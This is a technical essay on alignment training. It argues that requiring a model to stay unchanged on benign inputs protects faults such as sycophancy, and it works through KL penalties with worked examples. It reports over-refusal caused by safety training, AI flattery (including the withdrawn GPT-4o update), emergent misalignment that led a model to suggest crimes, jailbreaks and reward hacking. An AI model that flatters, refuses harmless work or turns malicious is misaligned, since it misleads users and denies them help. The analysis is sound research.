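# Why "unchanged on benign inputs" is the wrong requirement for most alignment training, and what to require instead

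## What "unchanged on benign inputs" asks of a trained model

Developers train large language models in stages, and some of the later stages are safety training, meant to make the model less likely to help with a crime or be talked out of a refusal. This training can also make the model refuse harmless questions or do worse at arithmetic. So developers often require the new model to answer benign inputs as the old one did. Benign inputs are ordinary requests with no harmful aim and no attempt to defeat the model's safeguards. This requirement is the identity rule, and the old model, a copy from before the safety training began, is the reference model.

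How strict the rule is depends on what counts as answering "as the old one did", and defining that precisely requires some technical setup.

### Probabilities, post-training and rewards

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so two runs on the same question can give different wording. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it.

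The first stage, pretraining, fits these probabilities to a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may simply add similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful. Part of it trains the model to imitate selected example answers. Another part shifts probability towards answers with high rewards, where a reward is a single number that rates an answer. A program can compute the reward when the answer can be checked, as with a sum. Otherwise, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers usually supplies it.

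The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too hard can lose abilities or drift into nonsense. The usual brake is a penalty on distance from the reference model. As Lambert sets it out, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to its starting point. Most systems that learn from human feedback include some version of this penalty.

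KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the newly trained model gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence from reference to new model is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), which is 0.230 − 0.139, or about 0.09. It would be zero only if the probabilities had not changed. Putting the new model first gives about 0.10 for the same shift. The divergence with the reference first heavily penalises taking probability away from answers the reference model favoured, while the reverse order heavily penalises adding probability to answers the reference model rarely gave.

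### Three strengths of the rule

The strictest version of the identity rule requires both models to give the same answer, word for word. Because sampling is random, evaluators normally set the software to always choose the most probable token.

A looser version requires a small KL divergence on a set of benign prompts, but a small divergence can still change several tokens in an answer. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies, and counted how often the most probable next token changed when both models had the same preceding text. The share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, because a small disturbance moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of its size. The multiplier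 on the square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a divergence of 0.01 per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of token choices would change, or about 4 to 17 in a 300-token answer. Any one of these changes can alter the rest of the answer. These figures come from compression, and safety training pushes a model in chosen directions, so its multiplier could be quite different.

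The loosest version requires only that average benchmark scores stay the same. Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference model might answer "Canberra," while the new model answers "What a wonderful question! It's Canberra, and you clearly have a gift for geography." A grader marks both correct, so the score doesn't change, but the new answer adds flattery, which the strictest version would rule out.

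A model's average score on a benchmark can stay the same while the pattern of right and wrong answers changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a paper on compression, therefore proposed counting "flips", the number of answers that go from right to wrong plus the number that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between those two numbers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied the idea to 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those they got different items right. Ordinary model updates show the same thing. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports reliable changes on 21% of benchmark items after a minor update to a Llama model and on 28% after a generational update to a Qwen model, with a modest gain in the average in both cases.

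These versions of the requirement differ in strength. Identical probabilities guarantee identical scores. A small KL divergence over whole answers limits how far the average score can move on the prompts where the divergence was measured. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is the square root of half the divergence. But answers can change even when scores stay equal, so a developer who reports "no change on benign inputs" and has only benchmark averages to show has tested the loosest version.

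### The rule as a loss on benign prompts

The most literal way to train for the identity rule is to put KL divergence on benign prompts into the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, do this as part of a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method works on the model's internal activations. It searches for vectors that, once added to those activations, turn refusals into compliance, and then trains the model to refuse in spite of them. One loss term rewards refusal of harmful prompts. The other covers benign prompts:

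L_benign = average over x of Σₜ KL( p₀(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ, v) )

- x is a benign prompt. The benign training set has 1,000 of them, from a collection of ordinary chats.
- sₜ is the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the reference model's own answer to it. Training compares the two models along the path that the reference model took.
- p₀(· | sₜ) is the reference model's distribution over the next token at that point. It never changes during training.
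- p(· | sₜ, v) is the same distribution for the model in training, with one of the hostile vectors v added to its activations. The new model has to match the old one even while something is disturbing it.
- The sum runs over every token of the answer. A long answer therefore weighs more than a short one.

Each KL term is zero or positive, so the loss reaches zero only where the new model reproduces the reference model's probabilities at every step. The loss measures only distance from those probabilities, so it penalizes an answer better than the reference model's as much as a worse one that is equally far away.

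The table gives the results before and after training. The first column averages the scores Chen and colleagues list for seven kinds of attack, and a higher score means more harmful compliance. The academic column is mean accuracy on three standard tests.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Win rate on instructions | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 → 4.1 | 5.6% → 12.5% | 50 → 48.5 | 79.4 → 76.8 |
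| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 → 4.2 | 10.0% → 19.5% | 50 → 47.6 | 63.9 → 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 → 5.3 | 1.2% → 4.2% | 50 → 48.5 | 58.1 → 57.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a favourable balance between safety and usefulness. Compared with similar defences it mostly is, since on Qwen and Llama the model trained with their defence refuses fewer harmless prompts than the other trained models they compare. But refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful about doubled on two models and more than tripled on the third, while average scores on general ability moved by less than three points. Training with an explicit identity term still changed the answers to many benign prompts of a kind that general benchmarks don't contain.

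The rule can also enter through the training data. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) samples answers to benign prompts from a frozen copy of the starting model, discards any that an automatic safety guard rejects, and trains on the rest. The paper proves that the filtered distribution, which is the starting model's own rescaled after the rejections, has the lowest KL divergence from the starting model of any distribution containing only accepted answers. If the guard accepts 99% of the model's answers to a prompt, that divergence is about 0.01. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 29.7%, and average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 45.0% to 44.0%.

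Not every recent method trains the model to keep its old answers to benign requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use a judge's helpfulness grade, from 1 to 5, as the reward for these answers. A separate term limits how much the model changes by pulling its weights back towards their starting values, but the model still earns a higher reward for a more helpful answer than for repeating its old one.

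### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

A third approach restricts which weights training may change, and in which directions. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts with the goal of making the model safer while its general performance falls no more than a small tolerance below the original. This goal resembles the loosest version of the rule, but the paper's method, NSPO, aims at something much stricter.

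Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights, W. Run some general-ability data through the reference model and collect the inputs that reach one such layer as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's outputs are then WK. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, the outputs become

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

and whenever ΔK = 0 they stay exactly as they were. The changes with this property make up the null space of K. In a toy case, a layer takes in two numbers, and the second is zero for every piece of general data. Training can then alter the weight on the second number as much as it likes without touching any output on that data. A harmful prompt for which the second number is not zero will get a different output, which is what the safety training needs.

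Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free if a layer's inputs use it less than a small threshold. They measure this use for each layer on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. During safety training, they keep only the part of each update that lies in the free directions. They prove that a small enough step along this part does not make the safety objective worse.

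NSPO therefore holds each layer's output fixed only on inputs like those 1,000 examples, and only approximately, because of the threshold. When the researchers raised the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the free space shrank, general scores improved and safety got worse.

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reported rate of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for a Llama model and from 13.8% to 0.5% for a Qwen model. Qwen's scores on seven general benchmarks barely changed, apart from a gain of 1.2 points on olympiad problems. Llama lost about three points on instruction following and gained one on school mathematics. These are again averages, and the paper does not report how many individual answers changed. Work on the idea continues in *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a null-space projection to confine safety adjustments to directions tied to harmful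 content, also with the aim of preserving knowledge and response quality.

NSPO leaves out the usual KL penalty because it pulls the new model towards the reference model, which in safety training is the unsafe model. When Niu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, it became safe but lost general ability. Adding the penalty to the same algorithm restored general ability but removed much of the safety gain.

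### A fault on a benign input

A user pastes in a mediocre essay and asks whether it is any good. The reference model praises it with probability 0.9 and points out its weaknesses with probability 0.1. This is sycophancy, flattering or deferring to the user more than the facts warrant, but the prompt is benign because the user isn't asking for anything harmful. Successful training would swap the two probabilities. The KL divergence from the reference model would then be 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, some nineteen times the shift in the earlier two-answer example. A loss like that of Chen and colleagues would penalize the whole change and reach zero only if the model kept flattering as often as before. The guard that Lee and colleagues use screens for harm, so the praise would pass into the training data as an answer to imitate. NSPO would preserve the layer outputs that produce the praise if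 its general examples included requests for feedback. All of these methods aim to preserve the reference model's behaviour on benign prompts, so here the identity rule protects the fault that training should correct.

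## Deciding whether the rule fits the training

Whether the identity rule fits depends on which prompts produce the target fault, meaning the behaviour that the training should reduce. Before setting a requirement, a developer can collect examples of the fault and look at the prompts that produced them. If nearly all of these prompts came from people who wanted help with something harmful or were attacking the model's safeguards, as in a jailbreak, training can remove the fault without changing any benign answer, and the rule fits. If the prompts were ordinary, such as requests for feedback on an essay, fixing the fault means changing benign answers, which the rule forbids.

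| Training aim | Prompts that bring out the fault | What success does to benign answers | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Requests for help with a weapon or a crime | Nothing | Mostly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Harmful requests in disguise | Nothing | Mostly |
| Resisting prompt injection | Tasks involving a web page or file with hostile instructions hidden in it | Nothing | Mostly |
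| Reducing sycophancy | Requests for feedback, mistaken claims, personal dilemmas | Less praise, more disagreement | No |
| Reducing fabrication | Factual questions that the model can't answer reliably | Fewer invented facts, more "I don't know" | No |
| Reducing toxicity | Ordinary conversation, or harmless text to continue | Fewer insults and slurs | No |
| Reducing needless refusal | Harmless requests that sound harmful | Answers in place of refusals | No |
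| Compression (not alignment) | None, since there is no fault to repair | Nothing | Yes |

"Mostly" allows for requests whose purpose is unclear. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might come from a careful parent or a poisoner, and a developer who wants a more guarded answer has chosen to change what the parent sees. Other changes to benign answers are common side effects of this kind of training. The jailbreak defence of Chen and colleagues roughly doubled or tripled needless refusals. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones. The identity rule is useful here because it counts the extra refusals of harmless requests as damage.

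Compression stores a model's weights less precisely, or removes some of them, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Developers want the compressed copy to behave like the original, so every difference is an error, even when a wrong answer happens to become right. When developers train a model not to fabricate, however, a change from wrong to right may be what they wanted.

Many training runs have several aims. If one of them is to change ordinary answers, the rule can't apply to the whole run, even if it suits the other aims.

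### How much alignment training the rule misfits

Developers' lists of what they test give a rough check on the claim that the rule is wrong for most alignment training. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the headings in the chapters on safeguards, agents and alignment name 23 tests of particular behaviours, counting prompt injection once. Going by the titles, nine concern harmful requests or attacks. The other fourteen concern behaviour that can go wrong when nobody intends harm, such as needless refusal, political bias, misleading users and factual hallucination. But this majority depends on how three of the fourteen are classified. Two involve users at risk from self-harm or eating disorders, and one tests whether the model will lie under pressure. If those three are counted with the harmful requests and attacks, that group becomes the majority, by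 twelve to eleven.

OpenAI's lists lean more clearly towards ordinary requests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven outside sources of alignment tests. Only two consist of harmful requests, although several of the others are contrived stress tests. The fifteen traits targeted in training, including truthfulness and fairness, all matter in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also covers both kinds of request. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as covering risky situations and sensitive topics, but also default honesty, factuality, personality and style.

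Many kinds of alignment aim, probably more than half, involve faults on benign inputs. The lists don't show how much training each aim receives or how much harm each fault does. A laboratory could devote nine tenths of its safety training to refusing weapons requests and still publish a list like Anthropic's. The lists therefore support "most" for kinds of aim, but not for training runs or computing time. A developer judging a particular run needs only the row of the table that describes it.

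### The case for the identity rule

To apply the rule, a tester needs only two models and a set of prompts. Nobody has to write ideal answers, agree on what a good answer is, or trust a grader that may be biased. This is an advantage because alignment training often goes wrong when judging quality.

But without a judge, the reference model becomes the standard, including its faults. Related evidence comes from consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) built 108 test models by training open models to show a chosen fault, then applied seven consistency training methods. One method samples three answers to a prompt and trains the model on the one it gave with the most confidence. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor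 of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers. Under all seven methods, this sycophancy rose more often than it fell, with decreases in 12% to 42% of runs depending on the method.

The same training usually reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test. For methods that choose among sampled answers, Africa and Mani prove that the outcome depends on whether higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. If they are, choosing the top scorer raises the fault rate, and sampling more answers raises it further. If they are less often faulty, the effect reverses. Their experiments suggest that training on the model's own outputs, even without selection, also explains much of the change. The comparison with the identity rule is only an analogy, because agreeing with oneself differs from agreeing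 with a reference model. But the results do show that a pull towards a model's existing answers can strengthen a fault when no one checks whether those answers are right.

#### Harm that nobody foresaw

A second argument for the rule is that specific tests can only cover faults someone has thought of, whereas a comparison with the reference model can reveal any change that appears on the chosen prompts. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on very different ones, is good evidence for this. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

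In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned (further trained) separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested every copy on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or unethical behaviour. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

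The request for money-making ideas is a benign input. A developer who tested only the car advice would have missed the damage, but a comparison with the reference model on varied everyday prompts would probably have found it.

In a follow-up, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty that pulls the model towards the reference model prevents the damage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful answers in four fields and scored its replies to general questions. Before training, 0.08% of the replies were misaligned. Training on harmful legal advice raised this to 25.29%, but only to 2.21% with the penalty. In all four fields, the penalty cut the misalignment caused by plain fine-tuning by more than 90%. The researchers computed the penalty on the training examples themselves,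 without a separate set of benign prompts.

They also measured what the same penalty does to harmless learning:

| Task | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual operators | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with swapped operators (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions about Faroese texts | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

In the swapped algebra tasks, the operators exchange meanings, so a plus sign may mean multiplication. The model learned none of the swapped algebra under the penalty, but it learned the Faroese task slightly better with the penalty than without. This is plausibly because swapped algebra requires the model to abandon answers it already gives with confidence, while learning Faroese mostly adds an ability. Training against sycophancy looks more like the swapped algebra, because the model in the essay example already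 strongly favours praise. That remains a guess, since the algebra results come from single runs at one penalty strength.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, then measured how far the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Plain fine-tuning increased endorsement at larger training budgets, while fine-tuning with a KL penalty produced no statistically significant increase. But the penalty also limited gains on the training task. On the mathematics task, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the penalty (11.5% of the time, averaged over budgets) than without it (8.5%).

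Mixing ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data can also prevent unforeseen damage, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of such examples, choosing those to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. On the legal data, this held misaligned replies to 0.79%, and the model still learned the swapped algebra. About 15% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 23% after plain fine-tuning and about 2% with the KL penalty.

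Emergent misalignment is therefore a strong reason to compare every new model with its reference on a wide range of ordinary prompts, but a weaker reason to forbid differences. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. If the developer had used the misaligned model as the reference, this repair would have broken the identity rule on every prompt where it corrected the model's response.

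#### People build on existing behaviour

Users learn which prompts work, and companies write software that depends on answers in a certain form. Even a better answer can break that software if, for example, it puts an explanation before the number the program needs. A change can reach many people at once. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025.

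This argument supports keeping the features that people rely on, and giving them notice of changes or time on the old version. A company whose software reads dates from a model's answers needs the date format to stay the same, even if training stops the model from inventing dates. People may also come to rely on a fault, such as a chatbot's constant approval. Developers should then weigh the disruption of fixing it against the harm it does, and the disruption is sometimes a reason to change the model gradually.

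### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that OpenAI withdrew within days shows both the appeal of the rule and its weakness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which went out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In ordinary conversation, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

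OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of fresh data and of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy too, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

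The checks before release mostly gave good results:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style.

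OpenAI acted on the positive results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about a day. OpenAI was concerned that, besides annoying users, the model could harm their mental health, make them emotionally over-reliant on it and encourage risky behaviour.

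A check for sameness would very probably have flagged this update. Even without a test for sycophancy, comparing the old and new versions' answers to everyday requests for advice would have shown a shift in tone and substance. The size of the shift would also have been informative, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. But OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. A strict sameness check would presumably have flagged those too, and staff have little reason to stop a release over a warning they see every time.

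The identity rule would also have counted the repair, a return to the earlier version, as a failure, because the reference would have been the model then in service. In the essay example, the KL divergence is 1.76 in both directions, so an update that adds flattery and a repair that removes it get the same score.

Using the last version the developer trusted as the reference would only partly fix the rule. The rollback would pass, because it restored that version. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and after the rollback it planned further training to steer the model away from sycophancy. That training would fail the rule if it succeeded, because it would have to change ordinary answers relative to the trusted version too.

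### Counting only well-answered prompts as benign

A more promising fix is to narrow the rule so that an input counts as benign only if the reference model answered it well. The request for feedback on the essay then falls outside the rule, so training can replace the flattery.

However, the narrower rule needs a judge of quality, so it loses the original rule's advantage of working without one. A poor judge can also make the rule preserve bad answers. If the judge favors agreeable answers, as OpenAI found user ratings did, it will mark flattering replies as good and the rule will protect them. With a reliable judge, the developer could instead require the new answers to be at least as good as the old ones. That would allow improvements to good answers, which the narrower rule still forbids.

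It also runs into trouble when the same prompt produces good and bad answers on different samples. Suppose the reference model gives the correct date of a treaty 70% of the time and an invented one 30% of the time. If the prompt counts as well answered, the rule protects the inventions along with the correct answers. Cutting the invented share from 30% to 1% gives a KL divergence, with the reference model first, of

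0.7 × log(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.01) ≈ 0.78

This divergence grows without limit as the invented share approaches zero. If the prompt doesn't count as well answered, the rule doesn't protect the correct answers, and the model could drop from 70% correct to 40% without breaking it.

The developer could admit only prompts that the reference model always answers well, but sampling can't establish that with certainty. If the model invents an answer to a prompt 5% of the time, it still has about a 60% chance of giving ten good answers in a row. A stricter test also leaves fewer prompts protected.

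Judging each answer separately works better. The developer can filter the reference model's own answers for quality before training on them, as Lee and colleagues did for harm. If the judge accepts a share a of the reference model's answers, the filtered distribution's divergence from the original is log(1/a), with the filtered distribution as the first argument. That is about 0.36 for the treaty question and about 2.30 for the essay, where only one answer in ten points out the weaknesses. This is a sensible way to train, but it moves the model furthest from its reference where the reference was most often wrong, so it doesn't meet the "unchanged" requirement. It also can't supply a kind of answer that the reference model never gives, which might include admitting that it doesn't know something.

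Finally, a single answer can be good in one respect and bad in another. The gushing answer about Australia's capital contains a correct fact and needless flattery. If the judge gave the whole answer one verdict, the training would either protect the flattery or leave the fact unprotected. The judge has to assess the fact and the flattery separately, and the developer has to decide which the training must keep.

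## What the training objective changes and what it leaves alone

A developer who has decided what should stay the same in an answer still needs to know what a training run will change. For reward training with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the change, assuming that training reaches the best result its objective allows. Real training doesn't quite reach that result, but the formula separates the changes caused by the objective from those caused by the training process.

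### The best result the objective allows

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average reward under p − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Their β is the inverse of the one in Lambert's version, so a larger β now means a weaker penalty and stronger pressure from the reward. The distribution that maximises this objective is

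p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) over all possible answers. In other words, training multiplies each old probability by a weight, exp(β r(y)), and then divides by Z so that the results add up to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get r(y) = (1/β) × [log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + log Z]. Put this into the objective for any candidate distribution p. The terms in p₀ cancel, which leaves

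(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise, so p\* scores higher than every other distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward measured quality perfectly. With the penalty, the target is a distribution over answers that still depends on how likely the reference model was to give each one. The Bayesian reading also separates failures where the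 reward defines the wrong target from failures where training doesn't reach the target.

### What stays the same

The formula multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β r(y))/Z. All answers to a prompt keep their old probabilities only if this factor is the same for each of them, so every answer the model might give must receive the same reward, whether high or low.

At the optimum, the identity rule therefore holds on a prompt only if every answer to it gets the same reward. In the essay example, reversing the probabilities of 0.9 for praise and 0.1 for criticism requires weighting criticism 81 times as heavily as praise. If both kinds of feedback get the same reward, the model still praises the essay 90% of the time, no matter how strong the training is.

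A weaker kind of preservation holds much more often. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers to the same prompt. In the present notation, their result is

log( p\*(y₁)/p\*(y₂) ) = log( p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂) ) + β × ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds between the answers stay as they were, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model gave one correct explanation three times as often as another, and both earn the maximum reward. Training may double the probability of each, but the ratio stays at three to one. This also holds if the penalty uses the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, although the formula for the optimum is different.

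GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a drawback, because a good answer that the old model rarely gave stays rarer than an equally good common one. It is useful to a developer who wants to change one thing and leave the rest alone, but only if the rewards are very nearly equal. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³. Even a difference of 0.001 multiplies them by about 2.7. A program that marks sums right or wrong gives many answers exactly the same reward, but a learned reward model seldom gives two differently worded answers the same score, so some odds will shift unintentionally.

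### How far a behaviour moves

Usually a developer cares about a feature that many answers share, such as agreeing with the user or running to several paragraphs. Let g(y) measure such a feature. It might be 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in its average:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov( g, exp(βr) ) / Z

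The covariance is the average of the product of g and the weight, minus the product of their averages, all computed over the reference model's answers. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher weights. The proof only requires substituting p\* into the average of g. The theorem holds for any bounded feature, including one that nobody considered when designing the reward.

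For a yes-or-no feature, the right-hand side becomes

s × (1 − s) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where s is the share of the reference model's answers that have the feature, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. If the reference model almost always or almost never shows the feature, s × (1 − s) is close to zero, and the feature moves little unless the weights differ greatly. A model that is sure of a fact is hard to push into agreeing with a user who has it wrong.

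Light training increases whichever group of answers has the higher average reward, but heavier training can reverse the change. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the outstanding 5% get 5. At β = 0.5, the average weights are 1.65 for agreement and 1.56 for correction, so agreement rises. At β = 1, they are 2.7 and 8.4, so agreement falls. A short trial run can therefore show a change in the opposite direction from the one a longer run would produce.

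Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and agreement with the user on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled N answers to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This experiment tested selection among answers, which is simpler than training.

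### A worked example

A user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be. The reference model corrects the user at length 30% of the time and briefly 10% of the time. It agrees at length 45% of the time and briefly 15%. The reward is 1 for a correction and 0 for agreement, regardless of length, and β is log 9, or about 2.2. Corrections then have a weight of 9 and agreeing answers 1.

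Z is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. Training multiplies each correction's probability by 9/4.2, or about 2.14, and each agreeing answer's probability by 1/4.2, or about 0.24. The result is case A in the table. Case B uses the same reward but a reference model whose corrections are nearly always long.

| Answer | Weight | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, long | 9 | 30% → 64.3% | 36% → 77.1% |
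| Correction, short | 9 | 10% → 21.4% | 4% → 8.6% |
| Agreement, long | 1 | 45% → 10.7% | 30% → 7.1% |
| Agreement, short | 1 | 15% → 3.6% | 30% → 7.1% |
| All agreement | | 60% → 14.3% | 60% → 14.3% |
| All long answers | | 75% → 75% | 66% → 84.3% |
| KL(new ‖ reference) | | 0.448 | 0.448 |

The theorem gives the same fall in agreement. The average of the product of g and the weight is 0.6, and the product of their averages is 0.6 × 4.2 = 2.52. The covariance is therefore 0.6 − 2.52 = −1.92, and dividing it by the average weight, 4.2, gives a fall of 45.7 percentage points.

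In case A, three quarters of the answers in each group were long, so length had no covariance with the weight and the share of long answers stayed at 75%. In case B, 90% of corrections were long, compared with only half of the agreeing answers. Because training favoured corrections, the share of long answers rose from 66% to 84%, although nobody rewarded length. The share among corrections stayed at 90%, so a tester who looked only at corrections would miss the increase in wordiness that a user would notice.

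The KL divergence is 0.448 nats in both cases (nats are the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). It depends only on the factors by which the probabilities changed, which are the same in A and B. A developer who sees only the KL figure can't tell whether the repair had a side effect.

A limit on KL can even favour the side effect. In case B, any model that fixes the fault by agreeing only 14.3% of the time, while keeping long answers at 66%, has a KL divergence from the reference of at least about 0.567 nats. A limit of 0.5 nats would therefore reject that model but accept the wordier one. In both cases, a limit below 0.448 nats would block the repair itself, because no model that agrees only 14.3% of the time can have a lower divergence on this prompt. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, agreement could not fall below about 38%.

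In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach a similar reward. They noted that a change unrelated to the reward still adds to the KL, while a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little. KL was a good gauge of how far optimisation had gone within one training method, but they advised against using it to compare methods.

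### The closest model that doesn't add sycophancy

Suppose the reward now favours agreement instead of correction, but is otherwise worth following. Shapira and colleagues ask how to keep what ordinary training would achieve without the extra sycophancy. Among all models that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained model, p\*. The reference model only sets the limit on agreement, and the new model may differ from it in every other respect.

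Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such model, and that training can aim for it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty cancels the average advantage of agreement by subtracting the same amount from every agreeing answer, so the odds among agreeing answers and the odds among correcting answers stay as ordinary training would have set them.

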